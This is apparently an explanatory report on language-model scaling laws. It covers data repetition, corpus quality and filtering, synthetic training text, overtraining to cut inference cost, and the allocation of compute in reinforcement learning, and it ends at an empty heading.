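Developers rarely repeat all their data equally. They may have plenty of web text but very little mathematics or law, so they train on the scarce text several times without repeating the rest. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, studied this case with a scarce collection of 100 million tokens. This collection always made up 80 per cent of the training text, and general web text made up the rest.

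For Wikipedia text, the best number of passes tested fell from 48 at 35 million parameters to 32 at 50 million and 24 at 80 million. For a collection of formal mathematics and code, 16 passes were slightly better than 8 at 50 million parameters. But at 520 million, 8 passes beat both 4 and 16, with a loss about 0.5 nats lower than 16 passes and half as many training tokens. A count chosen with small models could therefore be badly wrong for larger ones. On medical papers and court decisions, reusing the best count from the 80-million-parameter models at 520 million raised the loss by 0.9 and 2.5 nats, respectively.

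The additive penalty can produce these reversals because it grows with model size, but the effective-data formula cannot, because more passes never raise its predicted loss for a model of a given size. However, each extra pass in these experiments also lengthened the run and added general text, so the results do not show how best to allocate a fixed budget. Wang and Kanamori mention a concurrent study in which the preferred number of passes rose slightly with model size when tokens per parameter stayed constant. They also cite work by Zhou and colleagues on "repetition mismatch" in mixture experiments, where a short test run may use a scarce source once but the full run would repeat it many times. Zhou and colleagues therefore match the amount of repetition in the two runs.

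Repeating a very small part of the text can do more damage than repeating all of it. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on mostly unique text plus a small repeated fraction. They suspected that the damage is worst when the repeated text is small enough to memorise but large enough that memorising it uses up much of the model's capacity.

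Chudnovsky and colleagues measured that damage in compute. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters, taking 90 per cent of the tokens from unique documents and 10 per cent from a smaller pool that they repeated. For the largest model at 20 tokens per parameter, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated roughly 155 times. The model reached the same loss as a run without repetition that used 67 per cent of the compute. For the smallest model, the corresponding figure was 81 per cent.

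Under the effective-data formula, that pool would be worth very little. The run would lose about 9 per cent of its effective data, equivalent to at most a tenth of its compute. The measured loss was equivalent to a third of its compute, which suggests that the repeated documents actively harmed the model. The conversion to compute uses a curve fitted to only six runs, and Chudnovsky and colleagues treat the exact percentages as less certain than the peak.

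Their trend for the worst case cannot extend to frontier models, because the most damaging number of repeats is almost inversely proportional to model size and would reach one, meaning no repetition, at about 60 billion parameters. They also state in their abstract that the most damaging amount of repeated data grows faster than compute, but in their fit it grows as compute to the power 0.93, which is slightly slower than compute, though faster than the total number of training tokens.

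### What better repetition is worth in compute

The compute-equivalent gain from a method that gets more out of repeated text depends on how much fresh text is available. The method may be useless, or even harmful, while fresh text is plentiful, and become very valuable once it runs out. One example is weight decay, a form of regularisation that makes memorisation harder by shrinking the parameters slightly at every update. Lovelace and colleagues compared a standard setting of 0.1 with a strong one of 1.0. The strong setting cut the overfitting coefficient P by about 70 per cent but raised the loss of runs without repetition at every budget.

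They trained the best allocation for each setting, with these losses in nats:

| Unique tokens | Budget (FLOP) | Standard weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10^18 | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | 3.13 | 3.08 |
| 250 million | 10^19 | 3.14 | 3.01 |
| 500 million | 10^19 | 2.92 | 2.93 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10^19 | 2.90 | 2.81 |

With 250 million unique tokens, strong weight decay at 3 × 10^18 FLOP matched standard weight decay at 5 × 10^18, a gain of about 1.7. At 5 × 10^18, strong weight decay reached a loss that standard weight decay did not reach with twice the compute. Standard weight decay had stopped improving, so the gain at that point has no finite value within the tested range. With 500 million tokens and 10^19 FLOP, strong weight decay was slightly worse than standard, so its gain was below 1.

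The 10-trillion-token example has the same problem. With both 2023 corrections, a perfect method that made repeated text as good as new and restored the value of surplus parameters would have a gain of 1.3 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 3.0 at 5 × 10^27. If surplus parameters already keep their value, the gains are only 1.07 and 1.3. In these calculations, the FLOP values are the reference method's budget. If the perfect method's budget is fixed instead, the gain is infinite above about 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP, because both corrections level off, so no amount of compute spent on 10 trillion tokens would match the fresh-text run.

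Gains in data efficiency can also require more compute. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a method that trains the model on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden. In models that already used strong weight decay, the method lowered the loss at every size tested, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. At 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million unique tokens, the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317 nats. Based on datasets of 200 million to 400 million unique tokens, Xu and colleagues estimate that the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

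If that factor held for the 10-trillion-token developer, the gain under the 2023 formula would be 1.1 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 1.6 at 5 × 10^27, before counting the extra compute the method uses. Processing each passage twice roughly doubles the compute per step, so at both budgets the method would use more compute than it saved. It would save compute overall only if the shortage of text were more severe.

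Xu and colleagues also found that, in their experiments, the same shortage of text raised the loss more in large models than in small ones. The Chinchilla formula predicts an equal increase at every size because it puts parameters and data in separate terms. An analyst who uses it to convert losses from data-limited runs into compute will therefore misjudge the gain by an amount that depends on the size of the model. Xu and colleagues propose a formula called SoftQ that links parameters and data, and it predicted their data-limited runs better than either the Chinchilla formula or one in the style of Muennighoff and colleagues.

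## Data quality and the best split between parameters and tokens

A model learns more from some tokens than from others, even when it sees each one only once. A page of spam takes as much compute to process as a page of a chemistry textbook, and the Chinchilla formula counts their tokens equally. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula's constants to the mixture of text they used. A developer with better text needs different constants, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with them.

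### Which constants better text can change

Three of the five constants could depend on the quality of the text: B, which sets the size of the data penalty, β, which sets how fast that penalty shrinks as tokens are added, and E, the irreducible loss. The earlier derivation gives the best ratio as

D_opt/N_opt = (βB/αA)^(2/(α+β)) · (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

With the refitted constants, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to B to the power 2.8. Text that lowers B by 10 per cent therefore lowers this ratio by about 26 per cent at every compute budget.

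Suppose each token of a new corpus has the same effect on the loss as q tokens of the old one. A model with N parameters trained on D new tokens then has a loss of E + A/N^α + B/(qD)^β. The same model would need qD old tokens, and so q times the compute, to reach that loss. With the best split between parameters and tokens, the compute-equivalent gain is therefore exactly q at every budget. For a given loss, the best model size stays the same and training takes 1/q as many tokens. For a fixed budget, the best model size grows by a factor of about √q and the token count shrinks by the same factor. A developer who switched to a corpus with q = 12 but kept the old ratio of tokens to parameters would get a gain of only about 7.

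If better text raises β instead, its advantage grows with scale. If it lowers E, the best ratio does not change, because E drops out of the derivation. Training text can affect the fitted E, although in principle E depends only on how predictable the test text is. If a corpus lacks some kind of writing found in the test, more of the same corpus cannot remove the resulting errors, and a fit would include them in E.

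Each row of the table shows the effect of changing one constant from its refitted value. In the row for β, the data penalty at 1.3 trillion tokens, the best token count for Gopher's budget, is held fixed. The gains are calculated with the older corpus's budget held fixed.

| Change | Best tokens per parameter at 10^19, 5.76 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Gain at the same budgets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24, 18, 16 | 1, 1, 1 |
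| B lower by 10 per cent | 18, 14, 12 | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 |
| β raised from 0.366 to 0.40 | 50, 23, 15 | 0.64, 1.0, 1.3 |
| E lower by 0.05 nats | 24, 18, 16 | 1.3, 4.7, 58 |

The changes to B and β are equally beneficial at Grok 4's budget of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Based on an experiment at 10^19 FLOP, however, researchers would accept the corpus with the lower B and reject the one with the higher β.

### Evidence from noise and from DeepSeek's corpora

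Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, measured the effect of quality by damaging text on purpose. They trained a small language model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of C4, at seven levels of quality. To lower the quality, they took a share of the documents, up to half, and replaced half the tokens in each with random ones. Their formula adds a quality term Q, the share of documents left intact:

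L = A/N^α + B/(D^β·Q^γ) + E

The fit gave γ = 0.40 for language modelling. Subramanyam and colleagues compare this with theories that predict a value of 1 or more, and conclude that the effective amount of data falls more slowly than quality does. But the exponent in those theories applies to the amount of data, while the fitted γ applies to the loss. Dividing γ by β, which was also about 0.40, converts it to an exponent on data of 1.01, so a corpus with half its documents damaged was worth about as much as a clean one half its size. The damaged documents taught the model almost nothing, but did little harm beyond wasting compute. In a translation experiment, where the damage consisted of blanking out tokens, the same conversion gives 0.69, and a half-damaged corpus is worth as much as a clean one 62 per cent of its size.

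The results are consistent with a change in B alone. Subramanyam and colleagues also cite earlier translation experiments in which moderate noise shifted the loss curve without changing its exponent. But they trained only one model size per task, so they could not separate the parameter penalty from E. Random tokens also only crudely approximate the difference between a forum post and an encyclopaedia article.

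DeepSeek found that the exponent differs between real corpora. Besiroglu and colleagues summarise the work as showing that parameters and tokens should still grow roughly in proportion, but that higher-quality data favours fewer tokens per parameter. The best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute on DeepSeek's early data and falls on its later data. A lower B cannot produce this reversal. If α stayed at 0.348, β would have to rise from 0.28 to 0.38.

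One explanation is that clear, coherent text becomes easier to predict after enough training, so extra compute is better spent on a larger model. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *ScalingFilter*, which scores each document by how much better a 774-million-parameter model predicts it than a 124-million-parameter model does, and keeps the documents with the largest improvement. As a check, they tested GPT-2 models of several sizes and found that loss fell faster with model size on Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText than on unfiltered web pages.

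That check is weak support for DeepSeek's finding. All the GPT-2 models had the same training data, so the check shows which text large models predict better, not which training text favours large models. The accompanying proof also keeps A fixed while α falls. With A held at its refitted value, lowering α from 0.35 to 0.30 makes the loss fall faster between the two model sizes, but it also raises the smaller model's parameter penalty from 0.74 to 1.80 nats. DeepSeek's own exponents come from fitted parabolas, which can mislead, as they may have done for Meta. The direction of the finding is plausible, since a lower B and a higher β both eventually favour fewer tokens per parameter, but the size of the effect at 10^26 FLOP is unknown.

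### Why losses on different corpora do not compare

Each corpus has its own irreducible loss, so researchers cannot measure the gain from a better corpus by comparing each model's loss on its own corpus. Suppose one corpus is more predictable than another by 0.05 nats but teaches a model nothing extra. At Gopher's budget, an analyst making this comparison would wrongly credit the more predictable corpus with the 4.7-fold gain in the last row of the table.

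Testing every model on the same held-out text removes that error but favours whichever corpus most resembles the test. A model trained on C4 has an advantage on C4 that is weak evidence of its usefulness elsewhere. Researchers therefore usually compare corpora by downstream tests, such as questions about science or everyday reasoning. *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data* (2024), for example, proposes a scaling law that predicts average accuracy on eight reasoning tasks from a token count adjusted for how diverse and how synthetic the text is.

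Downstream scores are noisier than losses. A loss averages over millions of predictions, while a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points when a model gets 40 per cent right. Converting scores into compute magnifies the error. If a tenfold increase in compute raises the average score by five points, a one-point error changes the inferred compute by a factor of 1.6. Small models also score close to chance on many multiple-choice tests, so a real improvement may not show up in their scores.

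The choice of tests matters at least as much as the noise. Li and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on filtered and unfiltered web text. Filtering raised accuracy on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, from 42.0 to 48.4 per cent, but lowered it on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 32.4 to 31.4 per cent. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing near-duplicates from a web corpus before sampling from it lowered the average score on 22 tests from 44.4 to 41.7, and the score on MMLU from 42.2 to 28.5, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

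### Seven recipes and seven corpora

An experiment published in September 2026 tried to separate progress in data from progress in models between 2019 and 2025. For each year, the experimenters chose one open model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public corpus, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. A recipe covers the architecture, optimiser, initial parameter values and learning-rate schedule. OpenWebText holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb is far larger, and its makers filtered it with a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model.

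The experimenters paired training recipes with corpora and trained models on each pair at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. For each pair at each budget, they varied the model size and used the loss on held-out text from the same corpus to find the best split between parameters and tokens. This step matters because imposing one ratio of tokens to parameters on every corpus would have penalised the better corpora. They then scored the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, and calculated how much less compute the newer recipes and corpora needed to match the older ones.

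| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10^19 FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 (1.45–1.57) |
| Recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) |

The 15-fold joint gain comes from compounding the joint annual rate over six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44. The new recipe adds a factor of only about 1.25 for a developer who already has the 2025 corpus, while the corpus adds a factor of about 4 for one who already has the new recipe. Data contributes more in either order, but its share of the logarithm of the joint gain is 92 per cent if the corpus changes first and 52 per cent if the recipe does.

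The experimenters nevertheless describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent. At 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, they fitted each pair's score as the sum of a recipe effect and a corpus effect, which explained 88 per cent of the variance. The other 12 per cent includes both interactions and noise, which they could not separate with one training run per pair. Effects that add in test scores would multiply in compute only if scores rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope for every pair.

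Some results show how fragile the comparison is. The recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, beat GPT-2's at the four smaller budgets but lost to it at the largest, possibly because of noise in the tests. Models trained on the Pile, a deliberately varied collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than those trained on OpenWebText. The experimenters suggest that little of this material helps with tests written in ordinary English prose. They had to extrapolate to get a gain for either the GPT-NeoX recipe or the Pile. Training with their version of the GPT-3 recipe also became unstable on the Pile.

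Tuning is another source of error, and the published error bars omit much of it. For most recipes, the experimenters tuned the learning rate at five combinations of model size and token count and interpolated between them, but for OLMo-2 they used a published rule. All runs shared one tokenizer and one batch size. The compute figures also exclude embedding parameters, as Kaplan's did. This overstates the gain from a newer corpus when it matches the old one with a smaller model. For models with GPT-2's proportions, counting the output layer would reduce a measured gain of 12 to about 10.

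The largest caveat is scale, since a budget of 10^19 FLOP is 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's. The experimenters expect data improvements to matter less in large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text along with good text. They also argue that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, by preventing instability or saving memory, and a small experiment cannot measure that benefit. Data also wasn't scarce at this scale. A run of 10^19 FLOP needs roughly 6 billion tokens, which even OpenWebText can supply without repetition, though it could not at ten times the budget.

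### A tenfold claim and a threefold spread

An earlier comparison at larger budgets gives more mixed results. The 2024 DataComp-LM project tested methods of building corpora and claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for its own filtered corpus, DCLM-baseline. But according to Gundlach and colleagues, most of the historical web corpora in the same study were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. They judged the evidence on data too uncertain to include in their main total, but acknowledged that newer corpora such as UltraFineWeb could have a larger effect.

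The figures of 3, 10 and 12 do not contradict one another. Older web corpora used fairly similar rules to remove spam and duplicates, while DCLM-baseline and UltraFineWeb rely on trained classifiers, so much of the gain may be recent. Because the studies used different corpora, reference points and tests, the figures also do not show that the gain shrinks with scale, even though the largest gain comes from the smallest runs.

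Some people who train models go further and argue that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Their main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model family from Alibaba. Its architecture and training set-up are close to those of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, but it performs far better. On this view, the improvement comes mostly from a larger corpus that is much closer to the abilities that tests measure, with large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Llama 2 might still be better at recalling obscure forum posts, which the tests don't cover.

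This argument rests on experience rather than controlled measurements, and the Qwen3 comparison changes both the quality and the amount of text. The September 2026 experiment is close to a decisive test, and its result supports the argument for small models, but it doesn't establish what the gain consists of. Training on a corpus that resembles the tests saves a great deal of compute on those tests and perhaps none on other tasks. The saving is real if users want what the tests measure, but an analyst who treats it as a general improvement in learning will overestimate how much it helps elsewhere.

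### Filtering leaves less text

Small runs benefit from a strict filter without the drawback that large runs face, which is having to repeat the filtered text after using it up.

For example, a filter might keep the best tenth of a 100-trillion-token stock of web text, with each remaining token worth three average ones. The table uses Muennighoff and colleagues' effective-data formula to calculate the value of each run on the filtered and unfiltered corpora, in trillions of fresh, unfiltered tokens.

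| Tokens processed | Passes over the filtered text | Value, filtered | Value, unfiltered | Advantage of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 1 | 30 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 40 trillion | 4 | 112 | 40 | 2.8 |
| 100 trillion | 10 | 234 | 100 | 2.3 |
| 200 trillion | 20 | 357 | 197 | 1.8 |
| 500 trillion | 50 | 473 | 452 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 trillion | 100 | 491 | 782 | 0.63 |

A dense model at Grok 4's budget would process about 40 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, so in this example the filter keeps nearly all of its advantage. It loses that advantage entirely at a little over 500 trillion tokens. The calculation assumes that both corpora lose value at the same rate when repeated. This agrees with Fang and colleagues, who found that better corpora were no more repeatable than worse ones when they measured loss on C4. But the formula leaves out the harm from memorising repeated text,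 so the filter would probably lose its advantage at a lower token count.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, a 2024 study, found such a crossover in models that match images with captions. A popular filter kept about a tenth of a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs. After 128 million training examples, filtering raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, but beyond 450 million, when the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, the unfiltered pool gave better results. Keeping the top 10 to 20 per cent of pairs was best with the smallest training budget, but keeping the top 40 per cent did better with the largest. The crossover point does not transfer to language models, because the image–caption models learn by comparing pairs with one another, and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool.

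For language models, Fang and colleagues compared DCLM-baseline with RefinedWeb, the corpus it was filtered from, which is about ten times larger. Ten passes over the filtered text beat one pass over the larger corpus at several budgets, as long as they increased weight decay for the repeated runs. Repetition still lowered the average score of their largest models, which had 12.6 billion parameters and processed 252 billion tokens (about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP). One pass over filtered text scored 0.550, while ten passes over a tenth as much text scored 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with double that.

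Fang and colleagues found that filtered text withstands more repetition when a model trains on many tokens per parameter. When they enlarged the model but kept the token count fixed, the larger, less strictly filtered corpus became competitive sooner. They expect a few passes over that corpus to beat many passes over the strictly filtered one when text is much scarcer than compute, a limit on the result that matters for frontier runs.

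Developers can select and repeat individual documents instead of choosing between whole corpora. Fang and colleagues varied how often each document appeared when training 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens. With a pool of 3.8 trillion tokens, using the highest-rated documents once each worked best. With a pool of only 280 billion tokens, many of them near-duplicates, it was best to use up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of the others. The best filter therefore depends on how much of the pool a run will use, so one chosen for a small run will not suit a run that nearly exhausts its pool.

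Larger corpora also contain more hidden repetition. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33 per cent of DCLM-baseline when they built it from a smaller set of web files, and 83 per cent when they used 20 times as many files. A developer who treats all the text in such a corpus as unique will overestimate how much new data it contains.

The gain from filtering a fixed stock of text therefore tends to shrink with scale, although the formula alone would allow it to stay constant or grow. Some evidence points towards growth. Xu and colleagues found that extra text helped their larger models more than their smaller ones, and better text might do the same. Gundlach and colleagues cite work in which a sufficiently good rule for discarding examples made errors fall exponentially with the amount of data, much faster than a power law. Nobody has published a comparison of corpora near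 10^26 FLOP that would show which effect is stronger.

### Synthetic text

Developers can also use one model to write training text for another, which could relieve the shortage that filtering creates. Tramel (2026), who works on synthetic data at Nvidia, distinguishes two approaches in the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*. One is to have a model write new material, such as textbooks. Microsoft's early Phi models did well for their size after training on about 7 billion tokens of this kind, but listing everything a general model should know is hard, and later versions went back to including web text. The other approach is to have a small model rephrase existing pages in a different style while keeping the facts. Rephrasing can produce trillions of tokens because the web already supplies the topics.

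Tramel's worked example comes from BeyondWeb, a 2025 rephrasing project. A model trained on 23.2 billion BeyondWeb tokens matched the accuracy of one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an ordinary web corpus. The published compute implies about 8 billion parameters for both models, so the ratio fell from 22 tokens per parameter to 3, as the formula predicts when each token is worth nearly eight ordinary ones. The BeyondWeb model used 7.8 times less training compute. The gain falls to 6.9 times after counting the compute used to generate the text with a 3-billion-parameter model, and to 5.8 times with an 8-billion-parameter model.

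The usual estimate of training compute, 6ND, leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic training text. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute per parameter as training on it, so generation adds a fraction of training compute equal to the generator's size divided by three times the trained model's size. A 3-billion-parameter generator adds 12.5 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model, but would add only 0.05 per cent for a dense model with 2 trillion parameters. A developer can also reuse the text for other models. Generation compute is therefore no obstacle at the frontier, though leaving it out can distort gains measured on small models.

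The value of a synthetic token depends on the rest of the training mixture. Tramel cites a 2025 study of more than 1,000 models in which training on purely synthetic text worked no better than training on ordinary web text, but models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster. Textbook-style text was harmful when it made up a large share of the mixture. A single value of q can't describe these results because the gain comes from combining the two kinds of text.

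Rephrasing text is also an alternative to repeating it. According to Tramel, the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model from 2025, found that ten different rewordings used once each worked at least as well as one rewording used ten times. Varied rewording may therefore slow the loss of value that comes with repetition. But it adds few new facts, and if every text has the same style, the benefit levels off during training. Tramel reports that BeyondWeb's models kept improving at 50 times the Chinchilla token count when trained on text in several styles.

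A common worry is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose rare information. The experiments that produced this collapse replaced the old data with new output in every generation. Tramel cites later work in which keeping real text in the mixture prevented it. Developers who rephrase web pages also keep real text in the mixture, but their source text still comes from the same finite web.

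## Training past the compute-optimal point to make models cheaper to run

The Chinchilla rule minimises only the compute used in training. A developer trains a model once, but running it (inference) takes about 2N FLOP for every token it reads or writes, where N is the number of parameters, so heavy use favours a smaller model trained on more text. Training a model this way is called overtraining. Unlike an overfitted model, an overtrained model is still getting better at predicting new text, but a larger model would have improved more for the same training compute.

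### The lifetime objective

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the training budget and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fixed the loss instead and looked for the smallest total of training and inference compute:

minimise 6ND + 2N·D_inf, with L(N, D) held at the target loss

Here D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process over its working life, counting both prompts and answers. They solved the problem numerically because it has no closed solution, but the condition for the best allocation is simple. The steps that gave the Chinchilla optimum now lead to

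αA/N^α = (1 + D_inf/3D) · βB/D^β

The bracketed term is lifetime compute divided by training compute. With no inference, it equals 1, which gives the Chinchilla condition. With the refitted constants, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters is about 7 times the Chinchilla ratio if inference uses as much compute as training, 21 times if it uses twice as much, and 87 times if it uses four times as much.

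Sardana and colleagues used the constants printed in the Chinchilla paper. To match the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters, when users are expected to need 10 trillion tokens over the model's lifetime, they recommend training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text. This reduces the total compute for training and inference by 28 per cent.

Sardana and colleagues also conclude that even a developer who expects about a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer. At their average of 285 tokens per request, that is only 285 billion tokens, so for a large model the benefit is mostly lower cost rather than less compute. Each operation costs more in generation than in training because a chip that generates text one token at a time uses little of its arithmetic capacity. They assume that chips run at 1 per cent of peak speed for generation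 and 50 per cent for training. At the quality of a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and about 7 billion requests, the Chinchilla allocation takes only 1.3 per cent more compute than the best one but costs 36 per cent more. The 1 per cent figure is the lowest they cite and applies to small batches, so a busy service, which can run larger batches, would save less.

### Llama 3 8B

Meta trained Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. This is 1,875 tokens per parameter, 94 times the Chinchilla ratio. With the refitted constants, the model's parameter penalty is 0.173 nats and its data penalty is 0.032, which add up to a reducible loss of 0.205. A compute-optimal run would reach the same loss with 34 billion parameters and about 645 billion tokens, using 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta used 7.2 × 10^23, 5.5 times as much. Spending all of that compute at the optimum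 would have produced an 81-billion-parameter model with a loss 0.054 nats lower.

In return, the smaller model uses 5.2 × 10^10 fewer FLOP to process each token than the 34-billion-parameter model. These savings equal its extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens, which would take three years at 10 billion tokens a day. Under the hardware assumptions of Sardana and colleagues, with the same price for every hour of chip time, the savings cover the extra training cost after about 1.1 billion requests. If generation ran at 10 per cent of peak speed, that would take about 10 billion requests.

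The break-even point comes from comparing only two models, and a model of intermediate size may use less lifetime compute than either. The table shows which model reaches the same predicted loss with the least lifetime compute at several levels of use. The last three columns give lifetime compute in units of 10^23 FLOP.

| Lifetime tokens | Cheapest model | Tokens per parameter | Cheapest | 34 billion | Llama 3 8B |
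|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 billion on 0.65 trillion tokens | 19 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| 1 trillion | 23 billion on 1.0 trillion | 43 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| 10 trillion | 13 billion on 2.6 trillion | 190 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 trillion | 8.7 billion on 10 trillion | 1,200 | 23 | 69 | 23 |

At 11 trillion tokens, where the other two models use the same amount of compute, a 13-billion-parameter model would use 43 per cent less. Llama 3 8B is the best choice only at about 190 trillion tokens. Saving compute is therefore a weak reason to train such a small model for so long unless demand is enormous. The high cost of generation and the need to fit the model into a particular device's memory are better reasons.

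The amount of extra training compute Meta used depends heavily on the constants. With the unrounded original constants, the matching model has 29 billion parameters and 1.6 trillion training tokens, and Meta used only 2.5 times as much compute as necessary. The break-even point hardly changes, at 10 trillion tokens, because the matching model is also smaller, so running Meta's model instead saves less compute per token.

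### Whether the formula holds this far out

Hoffmann and colleagues trained almost all their models on no more than about 100 tokens per parameter. To test higher ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. Only the smallest reached 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the others reached 1,000 at most. Loss kept falling throughout, and average scores on a large set of tests improved as it fell.

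The results count against Harm de Vries's earlier suggestion that a model below about 30 per cent of the compute-optimal size can never match the compute-optimal model, however much text it is trained on. The Chinchilla formula does imply a minimum size, because more text cannot reduce the parameter penalty, but with the refitted constants that minimum is 15 per cent of the compute-optimal size. Llama 3 8B is at 24 per cent, so it could match the larger model under the formula but not under de Vries's limit.

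However, extra text helped less than the formula predicts when fitted to shorter runs. Sardana and colleagues fitted the formula first to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, then to all their runs. For a 150-million-parameter model, the two fits predict nearly the same loss at 20 tokens per parameter. Going from there to 10,000 tokens per parameter lowers the predicted loss by 0.84 nats under the first fit and 0.57 under the second. Even the second fit matched the smallest model's longest runs poorly, and Sardana and colleagues concluded that the formula is not flexible enough to fit both these runs and larger models.

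If the refitted Chinchilla constants underestimate Llama 3 8B's loss in the same way, a compute-optimal run could match the model with even less compute. The full fit to those 47 runs implies that Meta used 9 times as much compute as the compute-optimal run would need, rather than 5.5 times. But that run would use only 2 tokens per parameter, which contradicts nearly every other estimate of the optimum, so the fit's constants are no safer to extrapolate than the refitted Chinchilla ones.

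### Speed depends on shape as well as size

FLOP counts also don't measure how long users wait. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025) found in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* that response times can differ by up to 3.5 times between models of the same size. In their tests, MiniCPM-1B was slower than Qwen2.5-14B, a model more than ten times its size. A model can run the calculations within a layer in parallel but must run its layers in sequence, so the delay grows with the number of layers.

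They added a term for the model's shape to the loss formula:

L = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β)·(1 + εR^γ)

In the new formula, R is the width of the layers divided by their number. A wide, shallow model answers faster but may predict slightly worse. Bian and colleagues set γ equal to α and β to simplify the fitting. On held-out larger models, the formula cut the mean squared error from 0.0033 to 0.0006. They used it to design a 1-billion-parameter model that responded 1.8 times faster than comparable open models at similar accuracy. All their models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

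They depart further from Chinchilla in their choice of constraints. They object that nobody knows a model's lifetime demand before training it, so they set limits on model size, training tokens and response time instead. Training compute is no longer limited directly. The developer uses as much as the other limits imply, so the optimal number of tokens is the maximum allowed.

### Reinforcement learning and repeated sampling

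Reinforcement learning makes inference part of training. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generating the attempts can take 70 per cent of the computing resources when they can run to 16,000 tokens. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this share varies with the task, model size and attempt length.

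Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and learning from it another 6N, so a token used once in reinforcement learning takes as much compute as four tokens of ordinary use. A smaller model reduces the compute for both steps. How much this should change the allocation depends on the amount of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75 per cent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Under the lifetime condition, that would raise the best ratio of tokens to parameters by only 11 per cent. But Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that the cost of post-training was becoming comparable to that of pretraining, and equal compute for the two would raise the ratio sevenfold.

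This calculation assumes that large and small models need to learn from the same number of attempts. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that a 32-billion-parameter model at first did better than a 72-billion-parameter model given the same compute, because it could complete more training steps. Among smaller models, though, the larger ones were ahead from the start.

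The most direct evidence goes against this argument. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a joint law for pretraining and reinforcement learning, then compared 400 ways of splitting each total budget between the two for each model size. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, but the best number of pretraining tokens stayed close to the Chinchilla allocation. Larger models could learn enough more from each attempt to cancel the savings from cheaper generation. The result comes from extrapolating fitted curves, so it leaves the question open, but the sevenfold figure is best read as what cost alone would justify.

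Repeated sampling gives another reason to prefer small models. If a developer can check answers automatically, a small model that tries many times may beat a large one that tries once. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for the number of attempts to the Chinchilla formula and fits it to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. For a fixed amount of compute per answer, the fitted formula predicts that heavily overtrained models perform best.

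They also compared trained models directly, at 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP of training compute. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters had a success rate of 49.9 per cent with 27 attempts. The best model from the ordinary range, with 455 million parameters and about two attempts, reached 27.3 per cent. The overtrained models won on all eight tasks, but on five of them the comparison model had 901 million parameters and so only about 5 training tokens per parameter, well below the Chinchilla ratio. Success meant that at least one attempt was correct, which helps a user only if the correct one can be identified.

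### Are frontier models 100 times overtrained?

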